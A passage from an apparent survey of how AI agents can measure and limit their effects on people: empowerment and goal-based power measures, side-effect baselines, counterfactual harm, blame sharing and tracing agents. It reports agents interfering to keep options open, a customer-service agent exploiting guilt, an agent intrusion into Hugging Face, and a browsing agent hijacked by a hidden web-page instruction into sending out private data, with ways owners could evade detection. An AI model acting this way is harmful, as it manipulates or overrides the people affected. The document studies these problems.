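The results were better in larger games. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. A leader waiting beside an apple has only one sensible action, so its immediate choice is low. The acting agent can raise it by coming to help. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum and its reward 94 per cent. With a partner that moved at random, they averaged 19 and 4 per cent. An acting agent that learned to raise the leader's choice helped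 it about as well as one that shared the leader's reward.

In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when its three protectors maximised the leader's choice than when they shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the choice score changes at every step, while the shared reward gives a large penalty only when a pursuer catches the leader. But in both games, the team calculated the score directly from the leader's policy, so the results don't show that an agent could learn the score by watching the leader.

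Another experiment used a problem with no physical space. The acting agent hands out three kinds of goods to two consumers, each of whom wants only two of them. When the agent handed out goods at random, the consumers' attempts to consume something failed 34 per cent of the time. The failure rate fell to between 7 and 8 per cent when the agent maximised the consumers' choice, and was 8 per cent when it knew their preferences.

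Computing time rises quickly with the size of the environment. The grid experiments took about 15 minutes each, while a foraging run took about 14 hours, even though the team had switched to immediate choice to save time. Immediate choice is also flawed because it is highest when a person's next action is hardest to predict, so an agent that maximised it would have a reason to keep people undecided. Someone who is equally likely to go in any of four directions scores 2 bits. If she settles on one direction and takes it 97 per cent of the time, with 1 per cent for each of the others, her score falls to about 0.24 bits.

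### Measuring influence: empowerment

Empowerment can detect a loss of influence that counting reachable states misses, as in the example of the door controlled by an assistant. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave the exact definition earlier, in *Empowerment* (2005).

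The definition starts from *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

mutual information = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

Suppose a woman stands in front of two doors and presses a button for the left or the right room, each half the time. Before she presses, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which room she will enter. If the button always opens the door she chose, no uncertainty remains afterwards, so the mutual information between her choice and the room is 1 bit. If faulty wiring opens the wrong door a quarter of the time, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If a door opens at random whichever button she presses, the mutual information is 0.

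Mutual information also depends on how often she presses each button. If the doors work properly but she goes left nine times out of ten, the mutual information is only 0.47 bits, because the outcome was already fairly predictable. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any pattern of presses could produce, which here is still 1 bit. Empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions over n steps and what she perceives at the end of them. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information given how people and agents actually behave, which here is 0.47 bits.

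The difference between full and effective empowerment matters for options that people rarely use. If nobody ever uses a fire exit, it adds nothing to effective empowerment, so an agent that protects only effective empowerment could block it without penalty. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, and consider the one with a key more empowered even if it chooses not to leave. By their formula, though, the key makes no difference unless the agent might use it. Full empowerment would count both the key and the fire exit, even if nobody ever used them.

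A measure of empowerment would also count abilities that nobody has any use for. Klyubin and colleagues point out that being able to produce and see a flash of light in the dark raises an agent's empowerment, whether or not the ability is useful in the ordinary sense. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues similarly object that features people have no interest in controlling could affect the measure.

The original definition of empowerment, however, excludes influence that a person can't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues mention a neuron that someone can cause to fire without noticing. Similarly, if a person posted a letter and never heard about it again, an agent that destroyed the letter would leave her empowerment unchanged. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring influence on the state of the environment instead.

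An agent can calculate someone's empowerment without knowing what she wants, but it needs to know more about how the world works than it would to count states. As Franzmeyer and colleagues note, it can't calculate her empowerment just by watching her. It needs to know which actions are available to her, including those she never takes, and it needs a simulator to find out what those actions would do.

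The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Klyubin and colleagues point to an iterative algorithm by Blahut that finds the capacity for a limited number of actions and outcomes, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five possible moves, there are 125 sequences of three steps and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. Effective empowerment is easier to calculate because Yang and colleagues can estimate it by running their simulation repeatedly.

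Researchers therefore often use substitutes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes one that measures how widely a person's final states vary when she acts at random. A method called Assistance via Empowerment uses this substitute, and Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the method in their two grids. The agent opened the door only when it looked two to five steps ahead, and it stayed out of the leader's way only when it looked one or two steps ahead, so it passed both tests only at two steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the substitute mixes in the acting agent's own empowerment. If so, the result is evidence against the substitute, not against empowerment itself.

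### Counting the goals someone could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their measure covers all the goals a person might have, without any attempt to find out which ones she does have. A goal is a set of states in which she would have what she wanted. For each one, the agent estimates her chance of getting there, discounted for delay, and then combines the chances:

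individual power = log₂(sum over possible goals of chance²)

If a person can be sure of attaining any one of four goals, and delay doesn't matter, her power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If an agent's actions reduce her chances of attaining two of the goals to 50 per cent each, the squared chances add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and her power falls to log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. Delay also reduces her power. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sure goal three steps away has a discounted chance of 0.73, and four such goals give her 1.09 bits.

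Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes. Without squaring, the chances add up to 2 for each person. With squaring, they add up to 2 for the first person, which is 1 bit, and to 1 for the second, which is 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive from a set of axioms that the exponent must be above 1. They choose exactly 2 mainly for symmetry, because full control over k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and no control over k equally likely outcomes scores minus log₂ k. This symmetry is convenient but is not evidence about how people value reliability.

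In the two-door example, with one goal for each room, the measures compare as follows.

| What the button does | Reachable rooms | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the chosen door | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Opens the wrong door a quarter of the time | 2 | 0.19 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Opens a door at random | 2 | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| Always opens the left door | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

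The last two rows show that an agent could, oddly, raise the woman's individual power by removing one of her options. If the wiring opens a door at random, sealing the right-hand door would raise her power by 1 bit because the outcome would become certain, even though she would have one room fewer and no more influence than before. Heitzig and Potham do want the agent to reduce uncertainty.

Individual power also accounts for people's mistakes, because the agent needs a model of what a person would do given each goal, and that model can include wrong choices. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other item. Her power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 items. With 100 items, she picks the wrong one so often that her power falls to 1.5 bits, while the upper limit on empowerment, set by the number of available outcomes, rises to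 6.6 bits. An agent that protects individual power therefore has no reason to give her too many options to choose from reliably.

The calculation works backwards from each goal, like that of an ordinary value function, so it avoids the search over action patterns that makes empowerment hard to compute. But the agent has to repeat it for every goal, and even a world with 20 states has more than a million sets of states that could be goals. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves efficient estimation and experiments to a follow-up.

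Someone therefore has to choose which goals go on the list, and the choice affects the results. Suppose the list has two goals, going out and drinking tea. If the agent locks the front door, the person's power falls from 1 bit to 0. If the designer instead lists drinking tea from each of seven mugs as a separate goal, the person starts with 3 bits and has 2.81 after the agent locks the door, so the same harm reduces her power by only 0.19 bits.

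Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and they suggest treating every possible state as a goal. Nobody then has to choose which goals to list, but whoever decides how much detail the states contain has the same influence. A designer can check for this problem by splitting one goal into several variants and seeing whether the agent's decisions change.

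### The case for ignoring what people actually want

Heitzig and Potham argue against trying to learn people's real goals because goals change, predictions about them are uncertain, and behaviour often doesn't identify them. A man who walks into the kitchen may want tea or may want to get away from the television. If the agent guesses wrong, it may help him with something he doesn't want and remove something he does want. An agent that considers a wide range of goals instead also needs no personal data about what each individual wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues add that people's goals may be hard to express and may even contradict each other.

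One objection to this measure is that it counts options nobody wants as much as options people need. Suppose a robot in a care home moves a trolley, uncovering two cupboards that a resident has never opened but blocking her way to the bathroom. If she could previously be sure of attaining any of 16 goals, she can now be sure of attaining any of 17, so her power rises from 4 bits to 4.09.

The things people need most are usually a means to many other things, which partly answers the objection. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that being able to reach many future states already includes staying alive and having resources. If the robot looks far enough ahead, it should find that a resident without her medicine or her wheelchair can do very little. This argument doesn't cover a weekly phone call from her daughter, which opens up no further options but may matter more to her than anything in the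 cupboards. The objection therefore still holds for things that people value for their own sake, however far ahead the robot looks.

In practice, these measures still depend partly on people's goals. Entropic choice and effective empowerment are both based on how people actually behave, which reflects what they want. In the apple experiments, for example, the leader had already learned to go for the apple before the acting agent began to measure the leader's choice. The skill measure includes goals more explicitly, through the probability that someone will try each skill.

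Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent starts without knowing people's goals, updates its beliefs as it observes them, and weights each goal by its current probability. In the care home, suppose the robot's observations lead it to give the bathroom a weight of 50 per cent, each cupboard 1 per cent, and the resident's other 15 goals 48 per cent in total. When the robot moves the trolley, the weighted sum falls from 0.98 to 0.50, a loss of about 1 bit, whereas the unweighted measure showed a small gain.

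An agent that learns people's goals slowly protects a broad range of options, while one that learns quickly becomes an ordinary assistant that concentrates on what it thinks people want. Fast learning brings back the risk of guessing wrong, and some of the errors will be hard to detect. If a resident has stopped going into the garden because the door is too heavy, the robot will infer that she doesn't care about the garden and see little harm in blocking the way to it. A designer could give every goal a minimum weight, so that an option never becomes worthless just because nobody has used it lately.

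## Deciding which changes the agent is responsible for

An agent that protects other people's options has to separate the losses it causes from those that would have happened anyway. It can compare the present state with the starting state and take responsibility for every difference only if nothing else changes the environment. Other people do change it, as when a care-home resident eats the last biscuit or a nurse locks the garden door at dusk. They also respond to the agent. If a robot parks outside the dining room and a resident turns back and misses her lunch, turning back was her own choice, but she would have eaten if the robot had parked elsewhere.

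### The person who wants to eat the sushi

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so a penalty for states becoming unreachable gives the agent a reason to stop her from eating.

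Under both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the agent took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state and left it alone with either inaction baseline. The agent also left the sushi alone under a simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the starting state. This was luck, because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty never changed.

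The future-task reward has the same fault. Suppose there are ten equally likely future tasks, four of them need the sushi, and there is no discounting. If the person eats it, the agent can still do six of the ten, so with β at 10 it receives 6. If the agent takes the sushi away from her, it receives 10. It would therefore give up to 4 units of its task reward to keep her from eating.

Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive in 2020 by adding a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The program runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, which gives a reference state. For each future task, it then simulates one agent that sets out from the actual state and another that sets out from the reference state. The acting agent gets credit only when both have finished, so in a deterministic world, where the same action in the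 same state always has the same result:

value of a future task = γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the task takes from the actual state, and n′ is the number from the reference state. With γ at 0.9, a task that is two steps away for the agent but five steps away by default is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the agent gains nothing by bringing it closer. A task that is impossible by default is worth nothing. The person eats the sushi by default, so the four sushi tasks are worth nothing whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to take the dish.

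Krakovna and colleagues define interference by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent earns only the extra reward. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They prove that the filter removes this incentive in a deterministic world. With the filter, each task is worth the lower of its values from the actual state and from the reference state, so no policy can earn more than the value from the reference state, which the baseline policy already earns. A designer can run the same test in simulation by switching off the task reward and watching whether the agent still moves things.

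In the sushi restaurant, an agent without the filter took the dish in every episode, and an agent with the filter never did. With values estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a visitor enters a room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. If the program simulates the baseline separately, an agent that stands still gets credit only when the vase survives both in reality and in the simulation, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that keeps the visitor out gets credit with a probability of 0.9, because only the simulated vase is at risk. The agent therefore gains 0.09 by interfering, although the vase was never its responsibility. Giving both runs the same chance events would fix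 this. A simulator can do so by reusing its random numbers, but nobody knows how to do it with a real visitor.

### Mistakes about what people would have done

The filter works only if the agent can predict what people do in its absence. In the 2018 experiments, the agent used a perfect model of the environment to make this prediction. In the 2020 experiments, it learned from experience what happens when it does nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where it hadn't yet tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as an exact model in small grids, but the assumption is poor in a room full of people.

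Suppose the agent wrongly predicts that the person will leave the sushi alone. All ten tasks are then possible by default, her meal again reduces the agent's reward from 10 to 6, and the agent takes the dish. If the agent instead predicts that she will eat the sushi, when she is saving it for a friend, the four sushi tasks don't count toward its reward, and it can knock the dish on the floor without penalty. The second mistake is harder to notice because the agent's score looks perfect.

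A designer can find both kinds of mistake by logging what the agent predicts will happen if it does nothing, having it stand still at random moments, and comparing the predictions with what people then do. The agent should also be absent on some days, since people may behave differently around a motionless robot than they do when no robot is there.

Even a correct prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing can be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent that compares its effects with those of the crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

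The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another of their simulations, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a change. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which would have meant undoing a rescue if the vase had been a person.

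The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this because it penalises each action only once, but it can miss harm that comes later. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. They therefore recommend an inaction baseline that runs from the start of the task. The task reward then has to prevent the agent from undoing its rescues, for instance by rewarding it for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for removing it from danger.

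### Comparing a person's outcome with a default

The baselines so far measure changes to the world. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action leaves a particular person than a default action would have:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

*Utility* measures how well off the person is. The expectation averages over what would have happened to this same person, given everything that did happen. Because the formula ignores cases where she is better off, one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

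The main example is a disease that kills half of patients if they get no treatment, which is the default. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |

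An agent that counts only recoveries can't distinguish the two treatments. Treatment 2 does harm because half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered without treatment. If the designer subtracts the harm with a weight λ of 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

This comparison also keeps the agent from treating other people's actions and chance events as its own doing. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages an investment for Alice. If the assistant is penalized for variation in her return, it will reduce or even cancel her investment rather than make a trade that is certain to earn her an extra $10, because the penalty includes market swings that the assistant didn't cause. An assistant penalized for harm instead never reduces her expected return.

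Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, any such objective will lead the agent to do needless harm after some change in the environment, meaning that another action would be at least as good for the person on average and less harmful. The considerate reward is such an objective, since it depends on the starting and final states and not on what would have happened otherwise. However, the result covers single decisions, so it doesn't carry over directly to long tasks.

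The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 20 per cent of treated patients die and 50 per cent of untreated ones do. These figures are consistent with a harm of zero, if every treated patient who died would also have died untreated, and with a harm of 20 per cent, if all of them would have recovered. A trial of treatment 1 would give the same figures. Narrowing the range requires knowing how each treatment works, and an agent in a shared kitchen would need the same kind of knowledge about the people in it.

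### When failing to help counts as harm

Under an inaction baseline, an omission is never a side effect, because the agent has done what the baseline does. Richens and colleagues let the default action depend on the situation. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob golf clubs he would have liked. She hasn't harmed him if the default is to give him nothing. But if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so withholding them harms him.

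They treat medical cases the same way. A passer-by who doesn't treat a dying patient fails to benefit him, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 harms him by withholding it. Treatment 1 would have cured 60 per cent of the patients who die untreated, so if survival is worth 1, the expected harm of the doctor's omission is 0.6.

The agent's expected action isn't always the right default, though. If a doctor follows guidelines that recommend treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, comparing the doctor's action with the guidelines gives a harm of zero. To find out whether the treatment harmed the patient, Richens and colleagues compare it with no treatment. They leave the choice of default to whoever uses the definition, so a designer has to decide what duties the agent has, and to whom. A delivery robot that drives past someone's spilled shopping does no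 harm if its default is to drive on, but a care robot might have a duty to stop.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level. In one example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. The self-driving car's driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. He would have suffered much worse injuries if it had done nothing, so compared with inaction it did him no harm. Bob argues that with a warning he could have swerved around the obstacle. Whether his complaint is valid depends on what level of safety he was entitled to and whether a warning would have helped.

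Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, the patient's family and the hospital can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the default. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues' definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Both accounts require someone to choose a default, and that choice often determines whether an action counts as harmful.

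### Harm that someone else would have done, or chose to do

A comparison with inaction also fails when somebody else is ready to do the same damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple formula gives a harm of zero. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a drone that bombs a refugee camp, killing people who would otherwise have died in a rebel attack.

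To deal with pre-emption, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did. She stole nothing, so if Alice hadn't stolen the clubs either, Bob would still have them. Richens and colleagues call harm measured this way *direct harm*, and harm measured with everyone free to respond *total harm*. Beckers and colleagues use a theory of causation that also permits holding some facts fixed in this way.

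Direct harm isn't always the right measure. Suppose Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve from stealing both. Alice's direct harm is 1, because Bob would have kept $2 if neither had robbed him. Her total harm is zero, because without her he would have had nothing. Most people would say she harmed him. But if Alice painlessly kills Bob to save him from being tortured to death by Eve, the numbers and the causal structure are the same, and many people would say she didn't harm him. Richens and colleagues conclude that whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer until someone specifies which kind of harm they mean.

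The same choice arises when harm depends on what the affected person decides. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes a customer-service agent that is instructed to reduce cancellations and finds that sending messages that make customers feel guilty works well. A customer who stays and keeps paying has made that decision herself. If the designer measures only harm that doesn't come about through other people's decisions, the customer's wasted money doesn't count. Measuring total harm would include it, but would also make the agent responsible if it correctly tells someone that a road is open and he then drives too fast on it.

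A designer could hold the agent responsible for a person's choice unless that person had the relevant information and a reasonable alternative. This rule would excuse the agent that gave directions but not the one that exploited guilt. Applying it requires a judgement about the person's situation that isn't part of either formula.

To see how much depends on this judgement, a designer can replay a logged incident in a simulator with the agent's action replaced by the default. In one run, everyone else repeats their logged actions, which gives the direct harm. In the other, they respond freely, which gives the total harm. If the two results differ greatly, other people's responses account for the difference, and someone should look at what those people knew. Errors in the simulator's model of people also affect the result of the second run.

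### Dividing responsibility for a joint loss

Pre-emption is harder to handle when several agents share a design. If two identical robots both block the same doorway, the absence of either one would have made no difference, because the other would still have blocked it. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways to divide blame in such cases. It studies agents with a shared reward, and defines the loss as the difference between the highest total reward the agents could have achieved together and the total they did achieve.

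An agent's *marginal contribution* is how much the total would have improved if that agent alone had acted as well as possible. The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine correcting the agents one at a time and recording how much each correction adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. For two agents:

blame for A = ½ × (gain from correcting A first) + ½ × (further gain from correcting A after B)

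Suppose two robots stop in a hospital corridor and delay a nurse, a harm we score as 10. In a narrow corridor, either robot alone would block her way. In a wide one, she can pass unless both are there.

| | Gain from moving one robot | Gain from moving both | Marginal contribution of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor: either robot blocks it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wide corridor: both are needed to block it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

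In the narrow corridor, moving only one robot achieves nothing, so marginal contribution assigns neither robot any blame for the loss of 10. In the wide corridor, it assigns a total of 20 for the same loss. The Shapley value averages 0 and 10 for each robot in both corridors, so each gets 5, and the shares always add up to the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four agents. Marginal contribution assigned too much total blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and none when at least two had to act together.

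The Shapley value has a serious drawback as a training signal, because an agent can receive more blame for doing better. Suppose one robot sorts parcels and another delivers them. The delivery robot can deliver the parcels immediately or check them first, and the team earns the following totals:

| | Deliver immediately | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Careful sorting | 10 | 4 |
| Careless sorting | 0 | 2 |

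If the sorting robot is careless, the delivery robot should check, which raises the total from 0 to 2. But checking also raises the delivery robot's Shapley blame from 1 to 3. If it delivers immediately, correcting it before the sorting robot would gain 2 and correcting it afterward would gain nothing, for an average of 1. If it checks, correcting it before the sorting robot gains nothing, but correcting it afterward raises the total from 4 to 10, for an average of 3. Its marginal contribution, by contrast, falls from 2 to 0 when it checks.

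Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable, because no method can at once distribute exactly the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, spare those who contributed nothing, and never blame an agent more for improving. The Shapley value is therefore better suited to explaining a loss after the fact, and marginal contribution to rewarding good responses to a partner whose behaviour won't change. To assign blame for harm to a bystander, a designer would also have to replace the agents' shared reward with the bystander's loss.

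Both calculations require information about how each agent behaves. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used a single best estimate of the agents' policies, they typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the error increased with uncertainty about the policies. Their alternative calculates an agent's blame under every policy consistent with the evidence and assigns the lowest figure. If the true policies are among those considered, no agent gets more blame than it would with full information, but more of the loss goes unexplained as the evidence gets weaker.

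Logs of every agent's observations and actions make these estimates more accurate. An investigator can then rerun the incident, correcting each agent alone and every combination of agents together. In the narrow corridor, correcting the robots one at a time would suggest that neither was at fault, and only correcting both would reveal the mistake. The number of runs doubles with each extra agent, so twenty agents would need more than a million runs.

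### Finding out whose agent acted

These calculations all assume that someone knows which agents were involved. Outside a simulation, the affected person may see only an account name and some unwanted messages. Chocron and colleagues argue that the affected service has records of what the agent did, while the company that hosts the language model has records of which account was using it, and neither can match the two sets of records alone.

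One example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

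Chocron and colleagues propose placing a recognisable signal, or *canary*, in something the agent will read. If an agent keeps sending complaints to a support desk, an authorised investigator could reply with a message containing a unique reference code. The investigator notes when the agent reads it and asks each company that hosts models to search its logs from a short period around that time for the code. A company that finds the code can identify the session and the account, then warn the owner or stop the agent.

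An owner who wants to avoid detection can have a program rewrite every message before the model sees it, which would remove the code. The investigator can instead use features of meaning or style, such as an angry tone combined with a particular topic. Each feature is common, so the investigator secretly picks several from a longer list and asks the company to look for sessions that contain most of them. If the investigator picks five features from a list of thirty and a session needs three of them to match, the owner has to remove at least three of the five to avoid a match. Because he doesn't know which five were picked, he would have to remove 28 of the thirty to be certain, and the agent would lose much of the information it needs for its task.

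Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with codes when the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide. The conversations used in the tests were synthetic. The method doesn't cover agents whose language model runs entirely on their owner's computers, because no outside company has logs to search. It also works only if the agent reads something new, so it can't trace an agent that did its damage once and never came back.

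A match can also be wrong. A company could measure how often this happens by searching for random combinations of features in periods when no one had planted them and counting the sessions that match. The affected service should keep the exact content it sent and record when the agent read it, and the company should keep the model's inputs and outputs with their session and account.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. Chocron and colleagues mention a browsing agent that reads a hidden instruction on a web page and starts sending out private data, which the account's owner never asked it to do. The company's logs would record the page's text entering the session. Rerunning the session several times with and without that text would show whether the agent sends out the data only when it reads the instruction. The logs wouldn't include what the owner's own software removed or added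 before the page reached the model, so the owner would have to record that himself.

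## Weighing several people's interests against each other

An agent that knows which changes it caused must still decide what to do when one action helps some people and harms others. Suppose a robot is tidying a workshop that Dana, Eli and Fay share, and the values of their situations start at 6, 6 and 4. It can move most of the tools to Dana and Eli's end of the room (A), spread them out evenly but less conveniently (B), or leave them alone (C). Each option takes the robot the same effort. Bold figures mark the best score under each rule.

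| Action | Dana | Eli | Fay | Sum | Lowest value | Total losses from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 2 | **22** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | **0** |

A has the highest sum. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the three people would do best on average under A, with 7.3 compared with 5 under B and 5.3 under C. But Fay, who had the least to begin with, loses so that the others can gain, and is not compensated.

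Under the worst-off rule, which researchers often call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, the agent picks B. The rule forbids helping better-off people by reducing the lowest value. But it gives no weight to anyone but the worst-off person, so the agent would still pick B if A gave Dana and Eli 1,000 each and left Fay with 4.9.

If the robot counts only losses, it picks C, which makes nobody worse off. But doing nothing always gets a perfect score under this rule, so the robot has no reason to help anyone or reduce an existing inequality. The rule also scores A and B the same, although A takes 2 from Fay and B takes 1 from each of the two people who had more.

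Other rules fall between these. *Nash welfare* multiplies people's values together, which gives 192 for A, 125 for B and 144 for C. Alamdari and colleagues mention *generalised Gini*, which gives larger caring coefficients to people with lower values. If the coefficient is 1 for the highest value in the workshop and 2 for the middle one, the robot picks A when the coefficient for the lowest is 4 and B when it is 5. Fay therefore ends up with 2 or 5 depending on a small change in a number that nobody can measure.

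### Six players and a garden

In the doll experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the agent left the doll for the six players in a different place under each of these three rules. An agent that considered only its own future tasks left it at its own entrance.

The caring coefficient was 10 throughout. The sum-based agent spreads the 10 over six equally likely players, so saving one of them a step is worth about 1.7 of its own steps, whereas the worst-case agent puts the whole 10 on the furthest player. Changing the rule while keeping the same coefficient therefore changes how much the agent will sacrifice.

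In the garden experiment, the agent weights each person's interests by a separate coefficient. Alice, Bob and the agent are each trying to walk from the same starting point to the same exit, and each receives a reward of −1 per step. Alice's garden lies on the shortest path, and she loses 20 if someone walks through it. The agent gives Bob's interests the same weight as its own.

| Weight on Alice | What the agent does |
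|---|---|
| 0 | Walks through the garden |
| 1 | Walks around it |
| 10 | Builds a fence, at a cost of 50, which also forces Bob to walk around |

The fence saves Alice the 20 she would lose when Bob came through. If Bob's detour takes four extra steps, the agent builds the fence when 20 times Alice's weight exceeds 50 + 4, so her weight must be above 2.7. At a weight of 10, the agent accepts a combined loss of 54 to save Alice 20. Bob's weight of 1 has little effect on the decision, since his four steps count as 4 against her 200. His weight would have to exceed 37.5 to stop the agent from building the fence.

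A designer who looks only at Alice can easily miss this failure, because she is better off than before. The designer can detect it by raising one person's weight in steps and recording what happens to everyone else.

### Comparing one person's values with another's

In the doll experiment, everyone's values come from counting steps, so they share a unit. The garden experiment has to weigh trampled flowers against steps, and the figure of 20 is an assumption. Watching Alice couldn't confirm it, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how she ranks the agent's policies (*Policy Aggregation*, 2024).

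In the workshop, Fay would make the same choices if her values were five times as large: 20 at the start, 10 under A and 25 under B. With these numbers, the sum picks B and the worst-off rule picks A, the reverse of before. The worst-off rule switches because Eli now appears to be worse off than Fay. Nash welfare still picks A, because every product is five times as large. But it picks C if we instead subtract 1 from each of Fay's original values.

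A common remedy is to *normalise* the values, so that each person's worst possible outcome counts as 0 and her best as 1:

normalised value = (value − her worst) / (her best − her worst)

If A, B and C are the only possibilities, Dana's scores for them become 1, 0 and 0.14; Eli's become 1, 0 and 0.33; and Fay's become 0, 1 and 0.67. A still has the highest total, but the worst-off rule now picks C, because A and B each leave somebody at 0.

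Normalising removes real differences in what people stand to lose, along with arbitrary differences in scale. Someone who may have to walk an extra metre counts as much as someone who may miss her medication. The result also depends on options the agent would never choose. Suppose the robot could also tip a shelf onto Fay's bench, which would leave her at −15 and the others at 5. Compared with that, her drop from 4 to 2 is small, and her normalised value under A rises from 0 to 0.85. The worst-off rule then picks A, although A's effects on everyone are the same as before.

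*Policy Aggregation* avoids comparing people's values by adapting voting rules, which use only each person's ranking of the policies. In the workshop, A beats B and C by two votes to one. But A would win by the same margin even if Fay lost everything she had under it, because voting discards information about how much people lose. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a mixture in which the members of each subgroup vote on a shared value function and the designer then weights each subgroup.

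In these experiments, the researchers set the weights. In a product, the developer or the owner would usually set them, and neither is likely to be in Fay's position. They would also usually decide whether a user should count for more than a bystander. The people affected could supply their own figures, though each would have a reason to exaggerate. At the least, a designer can multiply one person's values by two or five and rerun the agent. If the agent's choice changes, it depends on an assumption about scale, and the designer should discuss that assumption with the people who would lose out.

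### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by comparing people's power instead of their values. They calculate individual power from a person's chances of attaining her possible goals, and these chances run from 0 to 1 for everybody. Nobody can dominate the calculation just by having enormous values, as a "utility monster" would in moral philosophy. (Listing more variants of one person's goals would still inflate her power.)

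They combine several people's power into one number, P:

P = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the agent avoids inequality. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms.

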